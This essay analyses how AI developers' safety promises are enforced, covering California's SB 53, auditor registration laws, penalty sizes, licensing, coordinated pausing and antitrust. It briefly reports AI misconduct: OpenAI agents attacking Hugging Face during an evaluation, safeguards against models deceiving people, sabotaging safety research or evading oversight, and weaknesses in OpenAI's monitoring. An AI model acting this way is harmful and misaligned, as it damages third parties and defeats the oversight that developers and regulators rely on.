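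### How SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves developers to write most of the standard that binds them. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

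The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum amount of outside testing. But under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

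A state can therefore now enforce a promise that a company could once ignore and face only some criticism. The FTC's order against Facebook similarly attached fines to what the company had told its users. One advantage is that the state only has to show that the company broke its promise. It doesn't have to decide what makes a model safe, which few officials are equipped to do.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers each release a model without letting outsiders test its safeguards. The first promised in its framework not to release a model before such a test, while the second wrote only that it may consider outside testing where appropriate. The public faces the same risk from both models, but only the first developer has broken the law. Its lawyers will probably recommend the second developer's wording for the next version of its framework.

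Developers were already writing vague frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law gives them some reason to be specific, because a framework that said almost nothing about one of the ten subjects might not comply. A developer that has signed the EU's Code also needs a framework that meets the Code's criteria. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework. Until a court decides, a developer can't be sure how much vague wording protects it.

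Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. As written, this seems to let a company release a model under the new terms and explain the change up to a month later. It could not claim in the meantime to be following the old framework, because the law bans materially false statements about compliance unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

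Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code requires a developer to list each change, and SB 53 does not define "material modification". A company can therefore justify a revision in general terms without mentioning the promise it dropped. Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, itemises the changes across four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. But Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the framework, so readers could not check the list against them.

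Keeping two documents may also limit what the state can enforce. If SB 53 covers only the compliance document, a developer can put its firmest promises in the other and rewrite them without legal risk. The Attorney General might argue that any published policy on catastrophic risk counts as a framework, but no court has ruled on this.

SB 53 covers some conduct that the EU may struggle to regulate. The framework it requires must address risks from models a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review.

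The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers had followed their own protocols. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of internal models confidential. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before, so supporters had reason to accept a weaker one.

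### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that, at that rating, the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

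OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model was both highly capable at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

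Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already topped rankings for working independently. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

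OpenAI complied if its reading of this one phrase was the natural one. Otherwise, its "clarification" in effect changed the framework, in a different document and on the day of release. Good faith would not necessarily protect the company, because SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements covers false statements, not a failure to follow the framework. But the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity, and a court might treat an honest misreading as minor.

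The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public may never learn whether the office agreed with OpenAI or had other priorities.

In August 2026 a group of states wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law, when its agents hacked Hugging Face (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Ordinary laws like these apply regardless of what a developer has promised in its framework, so a developer can't avoid them by promising less.

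### New rules for outside auditors

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past year. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and the state can remove them from the register.

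SB 813 adds a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organisation", which must show the state that it has expertise in AI risk, but the bill does not require any developer to hire one. It also lets the audited company pay the auditor at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The auditor cannot be paid extra for a favourable report, but it may still favour the company in the hope of being hired again, an incentive that also affected Gujarat's pollution audits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

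An audit that follows the state's standards gives a company some help in court. If someone sues over harm from the company's model, the fact that it had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company gets this benefit whatever the auditor found, although a plaintiff could presumably use a critical report against it.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California's standards could conflict with national and international ones that were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Under the order, the state would publish its criteria for the higher grade by May 2027 and open the register by the end of that year.

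Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. A company that operates in all these states must meet the strictest rule on each point, so that rule may in practice become the national one.

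### Promises to the White House and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The request for an auditor makes the accord more specific than the White House commitments of 2023, but no court can enforce it, and a company that stopped taking part would lose only goodwill.

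That goodwill may be very valuable to a company, because the federal government is a large customer for AI, controls exports of the most advanced chips, and can help or hinder companies in their disputes with the EU. But these are reasons to please the administration, which a company might do without keeping the accord, particularly if a later administration loses interest in it.

Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work alongside staff can see things that a visitor might miss, such as unpublished tests. Embedding evaluators could have helped with the Commission's complaint that it learned of incidents from the press. But the company decides whom to admit and what they may see or publish, and it can end the arrangement. Evaluators may also become reluctant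 to criticise staff they share an office with.

Newsom's order asked experts to study whether California could place approved auditors on site at frontier developers. If the state required developers to accept them, a company could no longer remove an auditor for finding something embarrassing.

### What a breach would cost

In May 2026 Anthropic said its annualised revenue was over $47 billion. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

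| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it at $47bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 34 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.4bn | 11 days |

A run rate estimates a full year's revenue by assuming that a company will keep earning at the pace of a recent short period. The EU bases its maximum fine on worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far lower for a fast-growing company. If a company with a run rate of $47 billion had booked only $10 billion the year before, the maximum would be $300 million.

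The SB 53 penalty looks even smaller beside what a developer might gain by breaking a promise. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 2 per cent, a company earning revenue at Anthropic's rate would gain about $18 million. The fine alone would not make it wait, even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million.

The total could be higher if a company committed many violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them. A court might treat one release without a promised safeguard as a single violation, or it might count each day the model stayed on sale. With daily counting, the maximum penalty for 100 days would be $100 million, which Anthropic earns in about 19 hours.

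SB 53's fine is therefore unlikely to make a large developer comply. An official finding that the developer had broken its own safety promises might matter more, because customers, investors and people suing the company could use it. The law may also give safety staff more influence, because they can now tell their managers that missing a commitment would be illegal.

The EU's most severe sanction is to restrict a model's access to the European market. A developer could lose more from that than from a fine, but the restriction could also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, which makes the threat less believable.

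### When the standard itself moves

Governments can postpone or withdraw a standard after companies have begun to prepare for it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were late, and in July an EU law known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the law moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

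The delay was defensible, because companies can't easily comply with a rule before anyone has explained how. But it rewarded companies that had waited over those that had spent money early, and both may now expect the EU to postpone other deadlines. The Omnibus did not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

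In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether federal law will pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned the following month.

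Companies argue that one national rule would be simpler than 50 state ones, and it could also be stricter. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. In July 2026, Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* proposed that licensed outside assessors judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. But Congress might override the state laws first and then agree on little to replace them. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over concerns about AI. That makes it less likely that Congress will ban state laws without setting federal rules in their place, though Trump can still veto whatever it passes.

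A company that expects Congress to override a state law within two years has less reason to build a compliance department for it. California has meanwhile moved towards stricter rules. On 18 November Newsom's expert group recommended that the state set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). It also proposed that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours and that the state consider assigning auditors to them.

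According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom then said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. The legislature was not due to return until 7 December. If it misses his deadline, the decision will pass to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

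## How an outside standard could be made to hold AI developers

Under current laws, AI developers write most of their own safety promises, often choose their own auditors and mostly face fines that are small relative to their revenue. Researchers have proposed changes to all three, many modelled on arrangements in aviation, shipping or finance.

### A reward worth keeping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets aviation safety standards and audits whether each country's regulator enforces them. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the American regulator, the FAA, also checks foreign countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country fails.

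Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a similar system for AI, in which a new international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To discourage countries from complying only on paper, the organisation would probably assess whether their regulators achieved results as well as whether they had passed the right laws.

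Losing a market can cost a developer far more than a fine. If a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion earned a fifth of it in one market, exclusion would cost it $9.4 billion a year in revenue, more than six times the EU's maximum fine. Even a careful developer would lose access if its home regulator was lax, so it would have a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home.

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or financial enforcement did best. Governments may accept such enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which could explain part of the difference.

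Members would still have to impose the import ban, and each might leave the job to others. The proposal therefore makes the ban a condition of certification, so a country that kept importing uncertified AI would lose its own certificate. This penalty would apply unless governments acted together to stop it, whereas the EU's Article 7 requires them to act together before a member is punished. If a large market left, however, other members might follow.

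The comparison with aviation is weakest for the most powerful countries. They all want safe flights, but their interests in AI differ, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. Software also crosses borders more easily than aircraft. The threat of exclusion is therefore much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China.

A single government could offer smaller rewards without a treaty, for example by buying AI only from certified developers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, but at a rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic earns that in about a day and a half. A government that depends on a developer's model may also be as reluctant to drop the developer as the United States was to drop Boeing.

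Protection from lawsuits could be worth more. California's SB 813 lets developers cite an independent audit whatever its result. A legislature could instead limit damages for developers that pass one, but people harmed by a certified model might then receive less compensation. The protection is also worth little where lawsuits are hard to win. Trager and colleagues note that under American law it may be difficult to establish the right to sue over many AI harms, so a legislature might have to strengthen liability first.

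### Permission at each step

Trager and colleagues also outline three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, and would tell the regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

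The rule for data centres makes the threat of withdrawal more credible, because a regulator could stop a developer's next training run without first winning a lawsuit. Granting permission in steps also lets the regulator block part of a developer's business instead of all of it, as the FAA did when it capped Boeing's production.

A regulator could require developers to get separate permission before using a new model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. But approvals at three stages, each taking 30 days, would delay a model by three months, and the developer could lose its lead.

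The hardest problem is deciding what counts as passing, as Anthropic's inconclusive trial on biological risk showed. A regulator may never be able to approve a model if the law makes developers prove it is safe, or refuse one if the regulator has to prove it is dangerous. If the regulator later withdraws its approval, it can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall weights that the public has downloaded.

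### Auditors the developer does not choose

The pollution trial in Gujarat, which sharply reduced false reports, suggests how to make auditors more honest. Developers would pay into a common fund, a regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. Large developers should be able to afford this. At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic would take less than ten hours to earn the price of even a $50 million audit.

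Finding enough auditors would be harder. Random assignment needs a large pool, and few groups can test the most advanced models. With so few, the second team might often be checking the work of friends or former colleagues. Gujarat's auditors measured soot with standard instruments, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers. An auditor with full access could also leak valuable secrets, which is partly why Trager and colleagues would leave most contact with companies to national regulators.

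### Changing the rules and leaving them

To stop developers from quietly weakening their frameworks, Zhu proposes that they list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A longer explanation would not achieve this. On his strict measure, readers could not fully identify 70 per cent of material changes from prose accounts, compared with 61 per cent from itemised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The EU's Code already calls for a changelog describing how and why a framework changed, but a developer could satisfy it with a general statement that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive.

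Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which the company published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, while the written accounts omitted one and described another only in part. But the redline did not make clear whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the policy, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's claim that a redline would satisfy his proposed duty. A developer could also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial edits, so the list should identify the material ones.

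This duty would place little burden on developers, but it would not delay a change. A legislature could also require a notice period, such as 90 days, before developers weaken their rules, while letting them tighten the rules at once. Anthropic's staff and customers could then have objected to the loss of its pause pledge while the pledge still applied. A developer also couldn't drop a safeguard just before a release that required it. The main objection is that developers will promise less if promises become harder to withdraw. Notice therefore works best alongside a minimum standard that developers do not write themselves.

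A notice period achieves little if a company can leave overnight, as members of the banks' climate alliance could. A certificate could require a year's notice before leaving. It could also require a departing developer to keep its safeguards on models it had released as a member, and to keep admitting auditors for as long as people used those models. In the earlier example of a company whose membership had become worthless, complying cost 6 and leaving cost 2, so the company left. If these duties raised the cost of leaving to 7, it would comply, as long as breaking the rules still cost 8.

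Companies may refuse to join a standard that is hard to leave, so strict exit terms need to come with either a large reward for joining or a law that makes joining compulsory. A court or regulator also needs to enforce the terms, because a voluntary association has little power over a former member.

### Restraint that depends on a rival's restraint

Some developers may want to slow down but fear falling behind. In a mutual conditional commitment, each developer promises to restrain itself as long as the others do. Unlike a competitor clause, this commitment would have an outside body judge whether the others had kept their promises.

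Suppose that two companies, A and B, can each either restrain their development or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without an agreement, A does better by racing: it gets 8 instead of 6 if B doesn't race, and 3 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 3, although both would prefer 6. If only A promised not to race, and kept its promise, it would get 0 because B would still race.

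Now suppose that both companies make conditional commitments and a checker detects any racing at once. If either races, the other immediately does too, so neither can get 8 or be left with 0. Each has to choose between 6 if both restrain themselves and 3 if both race, so both restrain themselves.

Real checks will miss some cheating. Let v be the chance that the checker catches a company that races in secret, in which case its rival races too and both get 3. Cheating on a rival that restrains itself is then worth

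3v + 8(1 − v) = 8 − 5v.

This is less than 6 only if v is above 40 per cent. But A may also suspect that B is cheating. Let c be the chance that it is. If B is cheating, A can expect only 3v by restraining itself, compared with 3 by racing. A therefore restrains itself only if

(1 − c)(5v − 2) > 3c(1 − v).

| Chance that the checker catches cheating | Value of cheating on an honest rival | A restrains itself if the chance that B is cheating is below |
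|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | No level is low enough |
| 50% | 5.5 | 25% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 63% |
| 90% | 3.5 | 89% |

A checker that catches half of all cheating is good enough for companies that trust each other, but not for companies that think cheating is 30 per cent likely. Outside evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, so trust may be hard to maintain.

Checks must also catch more cheating when a lead is worth more. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 8, the checker would have to catch more than 82 per cent of cheating, even between companies that fully trusted each other. At 100, it would have to catch about 97 per cent. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem for governments. A country that expects advanced AI to give it overwhelming power may accept almost any penalty for breaking its word, and its leaders' intentions may change once that power is within reach.

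The example also leaves out everyone except A and B. If a third developer refused to join and took their customers, joint restraint might be worth less than 3 to A and B. They would then prefer to race no matter how good the checks were.

### Pausing through a shared auditor

*Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a detailed arrangement of this kind, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) summarises. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers learn of the result and also pause work on similar models. They resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

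The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing but face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
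| Legal requirement | A law orders the pause | None |

A shared auditor could provide the outside check that a conditional commitment needs, without rivals inspecting each other's models. But a single failed test would stop all the developers, so one mistaken result could halt much of the industry. If the developers also paid the auditor, that shared risk would give them all the same reason to prefer a lenient one.

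The legal difficulty is the Sherman Act, which bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition. Another law extends the rule of reason to many joint research projects, but Felstead thinks it probably excludes pauses. He suggests amending it to cover pauses that are time-limited, open to review and tied to specific safety findings.

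*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours in September 2026. Nine days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a suit claiming that the four had unlawfully coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, and Felstead notes that American courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation.

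Lawyers disagree about whether a joint slowdown would reduce output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its motive. The article also says the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers that agree on a minimum level of safety could similarly treat it as a maximum.

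Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from excusing harm to competition on safety grounds.

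A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress had added it to a defence bill. As described, the bill would protect developers that share warnings about a dangerous model, but it would not protect an agreement to stop building one.

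Developers could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it might respond to a proposed arrangement. A letter would suit a plan to share an auditor, but it would not stop private lawsuits or bind a later administration. A law requiring the pause would remove the antitrust problem.

### How far the comparison with states holds

No single body can offer an AI developer anything equal to EU membership. A company that loses one market can still sell in others, and private investors may keep funding it. Access to advanced chips is the closest equivalent because a few suppliers dominate production, but the countries that control the supply would have to act together.

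AI also changes much faster than the law. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and expected the threshold to need adjusting. California's SB 53, passed two years later, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend building certificates around lasting requirements for how a company is run and updating the technical requirements as AI changes. One of their lasting requirements is ethics training for developers, which a company could easily provide without changing how it builds its models.

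The reward for complying is less credible when the standard is unfinished. A country applying to join the EU has a large body of existing law to adopt, but an AI developer may not know which test a regulator will eventually accept. It might spend heavily on the wrong safeguard and go unrewarded, or receive a certificate only because the test was too easy.

Governments may also want powerful AI more than restraint. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) describe an American administration that supports the race because it does not want to lose its lead over China. A developer that expects its government to need its next model has less reason to fear losing permission to build it. The EU faced a similar difficulty when it threatened to withhold money from Ukraine while Ukraine was at war.

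The greatest difference may be that some harms from AI cannot be undone. The EU can freeze a member's money for years and release it after a new government repairs the courts, but no later penalty can retrieve stolen model weights or reverse an epidemic. A disaster could also cost more than the developer is worth, so no fine it could pay would match the harm. For these dangers, the outside body has to check before the developer acts, so weak tests and slow inspectors matter much more.

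In other respects, companies are easier to bind than states. The EU cannot remove a member's prime minister or close its parliament, but a government can seize a company's records, order it to stop selling a model and prosecute its executives. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. The EU's failure to punish Hungary under Article 7 is therefore weak evidence of what a determined government could do to a developer within its territory.

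### The case against binding rules now

Opponents of early rules argue that legislators do not yet know what to require. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's discussion, writing about an antitrust exemption, warned that Congress might pass rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Officials can amend guidance more easily than a statute. On this view, a premature standard could also make developers spend their safety budgets on passing the wrong tests.

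Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy dangerous products. That argument is strongest when the customer bears the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, the harm did not come from Hugging Face buying the model. Who bears the harm may also explain why Responsible Care seemed to reduce accidents but not pollution.

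The argument about premature standards applies much more to licences than to some of the other proposals, because a regulator needs a good test of danger before it can sensibly refuse a licence. Without such a test, it can still make a developer list its changes, give notice of them or accept an auditor chosen by someone else.

A second argument is that regulation protects large companies from new competitors. A $20 million licence would barely affect OpenAI but could stop a small company from entering the market. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they propose a way to structure talks on safety.

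Governments can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from the most demanding rules, as SB 53 does. But a company with little revenue could still train a dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power would cover such a company, though it would also make entry harder for the newcomers that might challenge the leaders.

Opponents also fear that strict rules would let foreign rivals take the lead, especially those in China. If American developers had to wait three months for each approval and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese developers could catch up, and the risk from advanced AI would remain. Supporters reply that market rules can cover foreign products too, and that limits on chip exports can slow rivals that refuse to join. Neither measure would stop a foreign government from using a powerful model at home or selling it in countries outside the arrangement.

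A large lead has dangers too. Patell and Guest argue that if rivals expect the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI, they might attack to prevent this. They stress that AI may never provide such power, but a rival government could still act out of fear that it will.
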